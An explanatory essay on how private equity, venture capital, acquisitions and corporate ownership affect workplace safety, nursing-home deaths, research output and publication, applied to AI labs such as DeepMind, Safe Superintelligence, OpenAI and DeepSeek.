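Workplace safety improved after private equity buyouts of listed American companies. In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (2020), Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw linked government injury records to the workplaces of companies bought out between 1997 and 2007. They compared each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry, over the four years before and the four years after the buyout.

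Before the buyouts, the workplaces recorded 6.7 injuries a year for every 100 employees. Afterwards the rate fell by 0.74 to 1.00 relative to the comparison group, a decline of 11% to 15%. At the average workplace in the sample, which had 448 employees, that means three or four fewer injuries a year. The decline began in the second year and lasted at least until the fourth, which fits changes in how the companies worked better than an immediate change in how they recorded injuries.

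Employers report these injuries themselves, so new owners might have discouraged staff from reporting them. Cohn and colleagues also looked at surprise government safety inspections. Before the buyouts, 33% of inspections found a serious violation. The buyouts lowered that to between 23% and 26%, depending on the comparison. The companies also don't seem to have simply closed their most dangerous workplaces, since job cuts were concentrated where injuries were already rare.

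Executives told the economists that the new owners had narrowed the business to its main operations and collected more information at every level, sometimes including safety records. The owners also appear to have gained from the fall in injuries. Companies whose injury rates fell further were more likely to return to the stock market through an IPO, typically the most profitable way for a private equity firm to sell. But good management may explain both the fewer injuries and the better prospects of an IPO.

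Injuries may have fallen partly because buyouts freed companies from stock market pressure. The decline was larger at companies that many analysts had followed, and at those whose shareholders traded often or whose accounts showed signs of inflating short-term profits. There was no clear decline after buyouts of companies that were already private. Gilje and Wittry (2022), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, found that safety in American coal mines worsened under listed owners, mainly in the mines where productivity rose most. These findings, along with the link Caskey and Ozel found between injuries and earnings forecasts, suggest that stock market pressure can harm routine safety work.

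Debt seems to reduce the safety gains from buyouts. Cohn and Wardlaw point out in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* that companies must pay for safety from the same limited funds as research and equipment. Injuries fell less after the buyouts at companies with more debt, but the estimate is imprecise and debt figures were available for only some of the companies.

### More deaths in nursing homes

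Private equity ownership had a much worse result in nursing homes. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) followed 4.2 million patients on short stays covered by Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. Between 2000 and 2017, private equity firms bought 1,674 of the roughly 12,400 for-profit homes in the data.

In a simple comparison, the share of patients who died during their stay or within the next 90 days rose by only 0.3 percentage points, or about 2%, after a buyout. But the homes also began taking healthier patients, which would have lowered the death rate even if care had stayed the same.

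The economists used distance as an instrumental variable to separate the effect of care quality from differences in which patients the homes admitted. Patients tend to go to a nursing home near where they live, so someone who lives closest to a private equity home is more likely to go there than a similar patient a few miles away, for a reason that should have little to do with health. With this method, the economists found that going to a private equity home raised the risk of death by 11%. Their figures imply that about 15 in every 100 patients would have died anyway, so the increase amounts to between one and two more deaths per 100 patients. An earlier version, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, estimated a 10% increase and a total of 20,150 lives lost over twelve years.

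The method does not fully account for how private equity firms choose which homes to buy. The homes they bought were larger and more urban than others, and might have affected patients differently from a randomly chosen home. Still, death rates had not been rising unusually before the purchases. The result also held for large chains that stayed the same size, so it does not simply reflect small homes joining big companies.

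Staffing changes help explain the deaths. Nursing assistants, who help patients move, wash and eat, worked 3% fewer hours per patient each day. The homes employed more registered nurses, who handle the more medical parts of care, and seem to have cared for the sickest patients as well as before. The extra deaths were mostly among lower-risk patients, who depended more on the assistants.

After the buyouts, the homes' interest payments more than tripled, and the homes paid more in rent on buildings they had sold and more in fees to their owners. Quality fell most at homes with larger debts and other liabilities. Reported profits did not change, but rent and fees can give a private equity firm a return without appearing as profit in the home's accounts.

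### Whether the owner pays for the harm

The results may differ because many workplace injuries cost employers money through lost work, fines and lawsuits, while a nursing home may lose little when its care gets worse. Public programmes provide about 75% of a typical home's revenue, and patients usually choose a home close by. Constantine Yannelis, an economist who worked on the nursing home study, told Quartz (*Nursing homes owned by private equity have higher death rates*) that the homes have little incentive to provide better care or even keep patients alive.

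A buyout changes how strictly managers follow the owner's financial interest, but it does not by itself change who pays for an injury or a death. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 million and prevents $3 million of harm. An owner who bears half the harm saves $1.5 million and should pay for the measure, and a demanding owner will make sure that careless managers do so. An owner who bears a fifth of the harm saves only $0.6 million. Easygoing managers might keep the measure out of habit or decency, but a demanding owner would cut it. Pressure for profit can therefore improve or worsen safety, depending on how much of the harm the owner bears.

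Evidence from within the nursing home industry supports this account. Quality fell mainly at homes that received an above-average share of their revenue from Medicare, which paid them largely regardless of how well patients did. Gupta and colleagues also cite research by Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, who found that nurse staffing improved after private equity purchases in competitive local markets and worsened where patients had few alternatives. Bernstein and Albert Sheen found that hygiene ratings improved after private equity firms bought restaurant chains, whose diners can easily go elsewhere.

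Other results fit less well. Injuries did not clearly fall when private equity firms bought companies that were already private, even though their owners paid for injuries too. Perhaps the previous owners were already strict about safety, or the improvement at listed companies came mainly from leaving the stock market. Some studies also found that nursing homes owned by private equity firms did as well as or better than others during the COVID-19 pandemic.

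Debt is a serious alternative explanation for the nursing home deaths, because safety was worse in both settings where companies owed more. But debt alone cannot explain why injuries fell after deals that typically left companies with much more debt. Most plausibly, buyouts make companies pursue their owners' financial interests more closely, and debt makes them less willing to pay for anything whose benefits come late.

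### What carries over to AI labs

The findings about debt apply least to AI labs. Private equity firms tend to buy companies with steady cash flow and little research. In the American data, the listed companies they bought spent less than half as much on research as other listed companies, after adjusting for industry and year. Even those with patents spent an average of only $21 million a year on research. Anthropic spent about 350 times that amount on computing capacity in 2025. A lab's cloud commitments resemble debt, but they pay for computing power that researchers can use.

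The British finding about private companies is closer to the labs' situation. Investors supplied money that the labs could not have borrowed from a bank, so total research probably grew. The comparison works best for a young lab that cannot otherwise pay for its experiments. It is weaker for a lab with more than $100 billion in reserve, and it cannot be used to predict how a lab would divide new money between capability and safety research.

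The injury results may not extend to safety research that takes many years, though nobody has tested this at an AI lab. Injuries began to fall two years after a buyout, early enough for the private equity firm to gain from the improvement before it sold the company. An owner planning to sell on the same schedule would have less reason to pay for slow, uncertain safety research, which is already vulnerable under Manso's argument.

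The nursing home study also gives reason for caution about relying on public safety ratings. The American government publishes a rating of up to five stars for each home, but earlier studies found that patients responded weakly or not at all to such information. Independent ratings of AI models might have as little effect if most customers choose on price and ability. They would have more effect if a bad result led to a fine or stopped a release, because the lab's owners would then lose money even if no customer left.

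Dangerous AI failures are also much harder to count than injuries. A factory with 448 employees records about 30 injuries a year, so its owner can soon see whether a new safety measure works. A lab may go years without the kind of disaster its safety research is meant to prevent, so its owner could not easily tell whether the research was working or the lab had been lucky.

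## What venture capital and acquisition do to research organisations

Most leading AI labs have taken money from venture funds, and DeepMind belongs to Google, which bought it. In other industries, venture capital has tended to increase both the number of patents companies produce and how often those patents are cited. Researchers at an acquired company, by contrast, usually produce less after the acquisition, although some buyers gain.

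### Paying in stages, with a sale in view

Venture funds usually pay in instalments, so they can stop if a project is failing. Suppose a drug costs $50 million to develop and has a one-in-ten chance of being worth $400 million. An investor who had to pay everything at the start would lose $10 million on average. If a $5 million experiment can show whether the drug works, the investor can pay for that first and spend the other $45 million only after a good result. The investor then gains $30.5 million on average.

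Funding a project in stages makes a long shot worth backing only if a cheap early test can show whether it is likely to work. If the same drug revealed nothing until the full $50 million was spent, no fund should back it. Lerner and Nanda (2020), in *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation*, argue that venture capital suits only a narrow band of technologies. They report that start-ups in telecommunications, networking, computer hardware, semiconductors, materials and energy together received just 5% of venture investment between 2015 and 2019. Some safety research also lacks a cheap early test, because the only convincing way to test a method may be to try it on a model far more capable than any that exists.

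Investors also think about who will eventually buy the company. *Science, Startups, and the Problem of Value Capture* (Masclans, 2025) estimated how start-ups and their buyers divided the gains from 5,823 acquisitions by listed American companies. Start-ups whose products were based on new science kept 46 cents of every dollar, while other start-ups kept 61 cents. The science-based start-ups had fewer and larger potential buyers, so they could not bargain as hard.

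Investors can pass over the more valuable project when science-based start-ups keep a smaller share of the gains from being acquired. Suppose a science-based start-up would create $80 million of gains and keep 46% of them, or $36.8 million, while another start-up would create $70 million and keep 61%, or $42.7 million. An investor with money for only one would choose the second. Masclans's draft covers only start-ups that found a listed buyer, so it leaves out those that failed.

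The disadvantage is smaller when a start-up can grow without selling itself, as Anthropic did. A small company that did only safety research would be in a weaker position, because its most likely buyers would be a few AI labs.

### Venture capital and patents

Venture-funded companies have produced a disproportionate share of inventions. Kortum and Lerner (2000), in *Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation*, studied twenty American industries over three decades. Venture funds may simply invest where inventions are about to appear, so the economists used a policy change in 1979, when the American government made it easier for pension funds to invest in venture capital. This increased venture funding for a reason unrelated to any new technology.

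By one estimate, venture capital may have accounted for 8% of industrial innovations between 1983 and 1992, although it averaged less than 3% of what companies spent on research and development. A dollar of venture capital was about three times as effective at generating patents as a dollar of ordinary corporate research spending, according to a summary by SSTI, an American organisation that promotes technology-based economic development. Part of that difference could be because start-ups have a greater need to patent their inventions.

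The industry figures cannot separate the effect of investors' money from the effect of their advice. *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring* (Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, 2016) isolates the effect of investors' involvement by studying new airline routes. In 1988, for example, Delta began flying direct between Boston and Salt Lake City, which made it easier for a venture firm near Boston to visit a drug company in Utah that it had already backed. The study compares 1,131 pairs of investors and companies for which a new route shortened the round trip, by an average of 126 minutes, with pairs whose journey had not changed.

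After a new airline route opened, the company's patents rose by 3.1% and the citations to each patent by 5.8%. Its chance of going public in a given year rose by about one percentage point. A local boom could have increased both flights and inventions, so the economists controlled for conditions in the company's and the investor's cities that year. The gains came mainly when the route shortened the lead investor's journey. Other investors tend to be passive, so this fits the explanation that visits mattered. In a survey of 306 venture investors, 83% agreed that a direct flight would lead them to visit a company more often.

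These effects are small, but they come from a saving of only two hours. They contrast with Bernstein's finding that patents became less important after companies went public. Investors who visit often may be less likely to punish bad luck, as Aghion and colleagues argued about large shareholders.

The patents do not show whether the visits changed which questions a company studied. An investor who knows a lot about software sales but little about deception in AI models might improve a lab's products without helping its safety research.

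### Investors with products of their own

Established companies that invest in start-ups seem to change the direction of research. Francisco Polidoro and Wei Yang (2021) studied 132 biotechnology start-ups that sold stakes to larger companies between 1980 and 2013, according to a summary from UT Austin, Polidoro's university. The larger companies mostly knew how to make drugs from chemical compounds, while the start-ups used newer methods from molecular biology and genetics.

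Polidoro and Yang scored each start-up's originality from 0 to 1, based on how widely its patents' citations were spread across technical fields. Under the formula economists usually use, a patent that cites four fields equally scores 0.75, and one that cites a single field scores 0. Before the investment, 15% of the start-ups scored below 0.5 and had patents that resembled those of established companies. Afterwards, 26% did, an increase of about 14 start-ups. Six years after the deal, the start-ups cited 97% more patents from their investor's fields.

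Polidoro argues that start-ups work on drugs their investor can easily develop because they need its help with clinical trials, regulators and sales. Start-ups might also become less original as they mature, whoever invests in them, and comparing the years before and after a deal cannot rule that out. But maturing would not explain why the start-ups' citations moved towards the investor's fields.

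AI labs depend on their strategic investors mainly for computing power. Several labs have strategic investors that compete with each other. Amazon and Google both hold shares in Anthropic, for instance, which makes it harder for either to steer the lab towards its own products. Their influence could be stronger where their interests coincide. Both sell computing power, so both gain if Anthropic pursues research that needs a lot of it. That would favour training larger models over safety work that mostly needs researchers, but it would also favour large safety experiments.

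### Less research after an acquisition

A buyer can redirect research more completely than a minority investor can. *Acquisitions and their effect on start‑up innovation*, a 2025 OECD working paper, covers 60 countries from 2001 to 2021. Start-ups were highly innovative before established companies bought them, and usually worked on technologies close to the buyer's. Afterwards the start-ups patented less, and the buyers did not patent more to make up for it.

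The paper raises the concern that some buyers wanted to remove a competitor, but there are more innocent explanations. Founders may sell just after their best invention, as with stock market listings. A large buyer might also file the start-up's later inventions under its own name, barely changing its patent total. If the start-up used to file five patents a year and the buyer a thousand, moving all five would raise the buyer's count by only 0.5%.

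Following individual inventors avoids that difficulty, because a person's patents can be traced whichever company files them. Ornaghi and Cassi did this for the pharmaceutical industry in *Acquisitions, inventors' turnover, and innovation* (2026), using European patent records and acquisitions between 1988 and 2015. An acquisition raised the share of inventors who stopped patenting altogether by 8 to 18 percentage points, and the share who moved to another company by 12 to 19 points.

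Ornaghi and Cassi then matched inventors at the acquired companies with others who had similar careers but whose employers had not merged. Each inventor who stopped patenting would otherwise have produced about two more patents, roughly 30% of the output expected over a career. Those who changed employer also produced about two fewer patents than their matches, so moving did not make up the loss. Inventors who stayed produced nearly one fewer patent each.

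Inventors who stay lose the fewest patents per person, but they can account for most of the total loss. In a hypothetical laboratory of 100 inventors, these estimates imply about 20 lost patents from 10 inventors who stop patenting, 30 from 15 who move and 70 from 75 who stay.

The most productive inventors were also more likely to leave or stop inventing after an acquisition, so buyers were not just cutting the weakest staff. Among inventors who stayed, those who worked with colleagues from the buyer lost very little productivity. This suggests that disruption causes much of the decline, though buyers may also choose the most promising people for joint projects.

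Some buyers shut down research deliberately. In 2021 the economists Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma showed that drug companies were less likely to continue a purchased project if it overlapped with a product they already sold. According to Ornaghi and Cassi's summary, the three economists concluded that buyers made 5% to 7% of the acquisitions solely to stop the project.

For example, a start-up might invent a drug that would bring in $100 million and cost another $60 million to finish. The start-up would finish it and gain $40 million. A buyer that already sells a similar drug would lose $70 million of its existing sales to the new one. It would have to spend $60 million to gain only $30 million in extra revenue, so it closes the project. Patients lose a choice of drugs, and the remaining drug can stay expensive.

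An AI lab has less reason to buy safety research to suppress it, since a better method for controlling models would rarely take sales from the lab's own products. Acquisition is a greater danger with companies that test models for several labs. If one lab bought such a company, its rivals might stop sharing their models with it, and the public would lose an independent tester even if every employee kept the same job.

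### Buyers that gain

*M&As and innovation*, by Farida, Fidrmuc and Zhang, reports a more favourable result for buyers. It covers 13,453 acquisitions by listed American companies, including 11,291 of private companies. The number, citations and estimated value of the buyer's patents rose 8 to 9 percentage points more after it bought a private company than after it bought a listed one. Buying private companies also led to more new collaborations between inventors.

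Farida and colleagues think private owners are better at tolerating the failures that new technology involves, while listed companies are better at developing and selling the result. The gains were largest in industries with many breakthroughs. Only a quarter of the private companies held any patents when the buyer acquired them, so the buyers were not simply acquiring existing patents.

The main comparison is between buying listed companies and buying private ones, so it doesn't show whether either is better than buying none. If buying a listed company cut a buyer's patents by 10% and buying a private one cut them by 2%, there would still be an 8-point gap, even though both reduced patenting. The economists also compared completed deals with withdrawn ones and reached the same conclusion, which makes that possibility less likely.

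Their finding is compatible with the losses at acquired companies, because a buyer can learn from a start-up and patent more even as many of the start-up's inventors leave. The effect on safety research depends on whether the buyer values the work enough to build on it, and a buyer looking for new products may not.

### DeepMind's freedom under Google, and its limits

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with money from venture funds and wealthy individuals. Google bought it in January 2014 for between $400 million and $650 million, according to press reports. The founders wanted a ban on military uses of their technology and an ethics board to oversee how Google used it. By their account, Google agreed, but it never named the board's members.

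For almost nine years Google asked DeepMind for little revenue. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of the lab's debt. During this period DeepMind built AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and later earned Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of a Nobel Prize. Its safety researchers also helped develop learning from human feedback in these years.

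Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, which draws on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, credits Google's cash with giving DeepMind's scientists this freedom. But Hassabis and Suleyman also tried to make DeepMind independent of Google. They persuaded LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion, and their lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let the lab go. Google refused. At the rate DeepMind was losing money in 2019, Hoffman's pledge would have lasted less than two years, so an independent DeepMind would soon have needed other investors or something to sell.

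Google's demands on DeepMind changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google saw a threat to its search business and declared a "code red". In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, and the combined lab took charge of Gemini, the model behind Google's chatbot and many of its other products. DeepMind also became more reluctant to publish.

The lab has moved closer to its parent since then. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became DeepMind's chair. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over daily operations, reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Kavukcuoglu is responsible for developing Gemini, for longer-term AI research and for the Gemini app, according to The Free Press Journal's *With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum*. An executive responsible for all three can move people and computing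 power from research to a late product without approval from anyone outside the lab.

In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three DeepMind engineers said that the change shifted power from London to Google's Californian headquarters. One described working 60-hour weeks to catch up with rivals. Google disputed that power was shifting and said that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. The engineers spoke anonymously, after Google had missed several release dates for a new Gemini model, so their view may be gloomier than the wider staff's.

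The founders' ban on military uses has not lasted. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, and dropped the promise in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Nolan reports that more than 580 employees signed a letter of protest. Alex Turner, who had spent over two years on DeepMind's safety team, resigned over the deal in June after arguing against it inside the company for months.

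AlphaFold is the best evidence that Google's money gave DeepMind freedom, since an investor who wanted sales within a few years might never have paid for it. The merger and the Pentagon deal most strongly suggest that Google also redirected the lab. But Google owned DeepMind throughout, so ownership alone cannot explain why the lab turned to products in 2023. The immediate cause seems to have been competition from OpenAI.

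An independent DeepMind would probably have moved towards products too, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Corporate ownership was not necessary for a Pentagon deal either. OpenAI, which a nonprofit controls, signed a similar one, while Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions. Google's ownership had more effect on which business DeepMind had to defend. One engineer told Nolan that Google fell behind on coding because it was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. A lab without a search engine would have had less reason to put those goals ahead of coding.

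DeepMind's history also shows a weakness in the acquisition studies, most of which follow a company for only a few years after it changes hands. DeepMind would have looked like a clear success over that period, because the pressure for products came nine years after the purchase.

### Venture-funded labs without products

Some prominent researchers have left the large labs to start their own. When Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026, he and his colleague Sanjay Ghemawat announced a public benefit corporation for research in machine learning, science and engineering. The Free Press Journal reports that Google will be a founding investor and supply cloud computing. Google will therefore have some influence over their work, but not the control it has over DeepMind's.

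GeekWire counted twelve AI labs without a product on general sale that had together raised about $30 billion, at a combined valuation of about $127 billion. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), one of the best known, planned to release nothing before it had built superhuman AI. In 2025 it had about 20 employees and a website with little more than a 223-word mission statement, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Investors still put in about $2 billion, at six times its valuation the previous September.

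Investors have accepted other unusual conditions. SSI published no research in its first two years, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), a Chinese technology report. When Meta tried to buy the company in 2025, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever refused, although a sale would have given early investors a large, quick profit. Meta hired another co-founder, Daniel Gross, instead.

The chipmaker Nvidia also invested in SSI in July 2026. The companies did not disclose the sum, but a source quoted in The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* put it at several billion dollars. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that SSI had raised $7 billion in total, which is consistent with that estimate because SSI had raised a little over $3 billion before Nvidia's investment.

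Nvidia agreed to invest in SSI only after getting rare access to its secret research, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026). Such private demonstrations can replace revenue as evidence of progress. They free a lab from the need to please customers, but they leave investors to judge work that other scientists cannot see. An investor may be more impressed by a new ability than by a careful finding that a safety method fails.

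Nvidia's investment also tied SSI more closely to Nvidia's business. SSI had relied mainly on chips from Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, is also an investor in SSI. The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* reports that the new partnership gives SSI access to Nvidia's next generation of chips and should increase its computing capacity tenfold. Exame adds that the two companies will work together on improving Nvidia's chips. This resembles the pattern in biotechnology, though changing chips need not change the questions SSI studies, and the extra capacity may allow research it could not do before.

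GeekWire contrasts these labs with biotechnology start-ups, whose investors release money in instalments as experiments succeed. Investors in the AI labs pay in one large round, largely because of the founders' reputations. Manso's theory suggests this should encourage exploration, because a lab with several years of money can survive early failures.

The investors are patient, but they expect enormous returns. GeekWire estimates that if early investors want ten times their money and only one of the twelve labs succeeds, that lab must become worth about $1.3 trillion. For an investor who bought into SSI at its 2025 valuation of $32 billion to get the same return, SSI must become worth at least $320 billion. Safety research without a highly capable system to sell would be very unlikely to produce that return. SSI says it advances safety and capability together, but it publishes nothing, so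 outsiders cannot tell how much of its work goes to each.

Other labs that put research first have not done so for long. OpenAI went seven years without a consumer product, then built one of the fastest-growing businesses in history. Inflection AI raised $1.5 billion, and in 2024 Microsoft hired most of its staff and licensed its technology. Reuters' *Nvidia in talks to deepen investment in or acquire AI startup Reflection* (2026) reported that Nvidia, which had already invested $800 million in Reflection AI, was in early talks about whether to invest more, buy the lab, or hire its staff and license its technology. Hiring the staff could avoid a long review by competition authorities, but it could end a lab's research agenda just as a purchase could.

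SSI may be changing course too. 机器之心 reports that Gavin Baker, who runs an investment firm, said in August 2026 that SSI planned to release its first model that month. A release before superintelligence would depart from SSI's original plan, and investor pressure would be one possible reason. But Sutskever had already said in November 2025 that there was value in letting the world see powerful AI as it develops, so he may have changed his mind without pressure from investors.

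## What investor-owned labs publish and what they keep back

Safe Superintelligence publishes nothing, and its investors accept this. The large AI labs published much of their best work for most of the 2010s, but they have since become far more secretive about how they build their models. Private money makes research less open in some settings, but competition explains why the labs changed when they did better than ownership does.

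### Why a company publishes at all

A company that publishes a discovery gives it to rivals, but one benefit is that it can hire scientists for less pay. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern compared job offers made to the same young biologists and found that employers that let scientists publish offered roughly a fifth to a quarter less. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reports that technology companies drew academics away from universities for a decade, partly by promising that they could go on publishing.

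Papers also build a lab's reputation with customers and governments, and a published method can become a standard that helps its inventor. In 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a free specification for connecting AI models to other software. Rivals adopted it, so Anthropic's models can now use tools that other companies built for competing models. A lab could also benefit if regulators adopted a safety test it wrote, since it would already know how to run the test.

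Drug companies risk less than AI labs when they publish because patents protect what they reveal. A rival that reads about a patented molecule still cannot sell it until the patent expires. AI training methods are harder to protect because labs use them inside their own data centres, where a patent holder could hardly detect copying, and because American courts have rejected many software patents as abstract ideas. Google patented parts of the transformer, but Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, doubts that anybody pays to use them, according to a *Science* article quoted by Roughly Daily.

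Delay can make publication worthwhile for a lab without patent protection. Suppose a training method earns a lab an extra $10 million a month until rivals discover it themselves after eight months. Publishing immediately would cost the lab $80 million, and publishing after six months would cost $20 million. If the paper is worth $30 million in recruitment and reputation, the lab does better to publish after six months than to keep the method secret, but worse to publish immediately.

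### How little AI start-ups publish

In July 2026 Quentin Loisel, Alejandro Sandoval-Lentisco and John Ioannidis posted *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups* on the preprint server bioRxiv. They identified 317 private AI companies that had been worth more than $1 billion at some point between 1998 and 2025, and counted the journal articles, conference papers and preprints that had a company researcher as first or last author. Those positions usually go to whoever did most of the work or led the project.

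Of the 317 companies, 166 (52.4%) had never led a paper, according to Herald Business. Together, the 317 companies led 950 of the 919,486 AI papers published worldwide in 2025, or about 0.1%. Sixteen companies accounted for 92% of all citations, and OpenAI alone for 39.4%. At OpenAI, which has about 4,500 employees, only eight researchers had written five or more of the papers.

The correlation between a company's valuation and its number of papers was 0.017, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Ioannidis and colleagues conclude that investors pay almost no attention to a company's academic record. There is also no sign in this figure that investors punish publication, since companies with more papers should then have had lower valuations. But if investors don't care about papers, a manager who wants to keep a result secret has little reason to fear that investors will object.

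The study has no comparison group of companies with other kinds of ownership. Outside investors hold stakes in nearly all private companies of this size, so the count cannot show how much the same companies would have published if a nonprofit or a wealthy founder had owned them. Many of the 317 sell software and do little research. The sample also leaves out Google, Microsoft and Meta, which publish far more than most start-ups but were already publicly traded.

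It omits blog posts and technical reports too, as Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the AI platform Hugging Face, told *Science*. That matters for safety research, because Anthropic puts much of its work on how models function internally on its own website. Ghosh thinks the place of publication matters less than whether a company releases enough code, data or model weights for others to check its work. (Weights are the numbers inside a model that determine how it responds.)

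Start-ups may also be publishing more than they used to. The full set contained 2,077 papers led by these companies. If the 950 papers from 2025 were counted in the same way, nearly half of the full set appeared that year, though many of the companies are young.

### DeepMind's publication rules and its staff losses

DeepMind published freely for years after Google bought it. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Demis Hassabis told *Time* magazine that the lab might have to share less, because some people read others' research and contributed none of their own.

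The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Staff found it harder to publish work that revealed commercially valuable techniques or exposed weaknesses in Google's products. One employee told the newspaper that DeepMind had stopped a paper showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than its rivals, and had also blocked one on flaws in ChatGPT in case its release looked hostile. A person close to the lab denied that it blocked papers on security vulnerabilities and said it gave companies time to fix the flaws before publication. DeepMind said that it remained committed to publishing and that the new policies would preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the field.

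These accounts come mostly from anonymous staff, but the embargo's length matters because models can go out of date quickly. Models less than six months old bring in most of Anthropic's revenue. If Google's customers switch to new models as quickly, a paper on a weakness in one model could appear after most of them have moved to its successor. A delay that does little harm to science when a paper describes a training method could therefore remove most of the practical value of a safety warning.

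DeepMind has also been losing more of its researchers. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left. In the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. In 2025 the ratio was 22 at Anthropic, 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. Thirteen of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have left DeepMind.

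Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. Stern's figures suggest that an employer that withdrew the freedom to publish would have to raise pay by a quarter to a third to remain equally attractive. But his data describe biologists more than twenty years ago, and an AI researcher choosing between multimillion-dollar offers may care less about publishing.

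The decline also coincided with DeepMind's turn to products and with rivals' offers of cash and pre-IPO shares. Current and former staff gave Nolan all of these reasons, along with low morale. Over the past year, 25% of those who left went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI. Both labs are at least as secretive as DeepMind about how they train their best models, so most of these people probably did not leave to publish more.

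DeepMind's research and engineering staff has also grown by about 27% a year since 2022. A falling ratio can come from slower hiring as well as from more departures.

### What private money did to university research

The best causal evidence on funding and openness comes from universities. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023), Tania Babina and colleagues studied researchers at 22 American universities. They compared changes in output among researchers whose narrow fields had a sudden, temporary drop in federal funding with changes among researchers in other fields. Each drop affected a whole field, so a researcher's own record is unlikely to have caused it.

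After a cut in federal funding, researchers published less and were less likely to start high-tech companies, but they patented more. Publishing tended to fall more among higher-quality papers, while the additional patents drew fewer citations and more often belonged to companies. Private funders had replaced part of the lost federal money.

The terms attached to private money are a more likely reason for the missing papers and extra patents than a shortage of money, which could reduce publishing but would hardly increase patenting. Companies that pay for university research often negotiate rights to the inventions and time to review papers before publication, whereas federal grants generally leave the inventions with the university.

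A corporate sponsor usually wants to use the research it funds, so it resembles Google, DeepMind's parent, more than a venture fund that hopes to sell its shares at a profit. The effect on openness could be larger at an AI lab than at a university if the lab relies on secrecy, because a patent at least makes an invention public. However, university researchers had federal money before the cut, while no leading AI lab has ever had public funding on the scale it now needs. Without investors' money, the labs might have done much less research.

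### DeepSeek, Moonshot and the case against ownership as the cause

If outside investors make labs secretive, labs without them should be more open. DeepSeek seems to fit this pattern. According to the latest public figures, it belonged mostly to its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and his hedge fund firm, High-Flyer, paid for its research. In January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that works through problems step by step, and a paper explaining how the lab had trained it. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper that September, with more detail on costs and safety tests. Any outside money DeepSeek has taken since 2025 could not have influenced those decisions.

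Because High-Flyer's profits funded the lab, Liang did not need to persuade investors that giving away its work made commercial sense. But in a 2024 interview he gave reasons for openness that would apply under many owners. He said that secrecy offers only a temporary lead over competitors, and that openness earns respect and attracts talented staff.

Other Chinese labs are open despite having outside investors. Moonshot, whose backers include the technology company Alibaba, released the weights of its Kimi K3 model in 2026. Ioannidis and colleagues found that Chinese start-ups consistently published more papers than American start-ups. Megvii, a Chinese facial-recognition company with many outside investors, had led 53 papers with more than 200 citations each, compared with 30 for OpenAI.

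Market position may explain the difference between the countries. Most Chinese labs have been behind the American leaders, so they have fewer secrets worth keeping and more need to attract developers. Open models also help them reach foreign companies that would not send data to a Chinese server, because those companies can run the models on their own machines. The Chinese government's support for open models may matter as well, and we cannot separate its effect from that of the labs' commercial motives by comparing the countries.

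American labs became more secretive without a matching change in ownership. Google owned DeepMind both when DeepMind published freely and when it imposed the embargo. In March 2023, while a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, the lab released a technical report on its GPT-4 model that left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Investors may still have influenced that decision, since the lab relied on Microsoft's money, but nonprofit control was evidently not enough to keep it publishing such details.

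A company can also release its models' weights while disclosing little about its conduct. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes an index that scores AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose about matters such as training data, risks and effects on society. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. DeepSeek scored below the 2025 average even though it releases its weights.

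The highest and lowest scores in the index do not correspond to type of ownership either. IBM, a listed company with widely spread shareholders, scored 95. Midjourney, an image-generation company that has never taken venture capital, and Elon Musk's xAI both scored 14. IBM sells mostly to large businesses, which often want documentation before they buy, so its customers may have pushed it towards disclosure more than its owners did.

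### Whether labs treat safety findings differently

Labs have less commercial reason to hide safety research than capability research. A rival that copies a test for deception will take few customers from the lab that invented it, and an accident at any lab could bring stricter rules for all of them. In the week its embargo was reported, DeepMind published a 145-page paper on how it planned to keep highly capable AI safe. Labs cover some safety topics more than others. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found that corporate papers concentrate on work done before a model's release.

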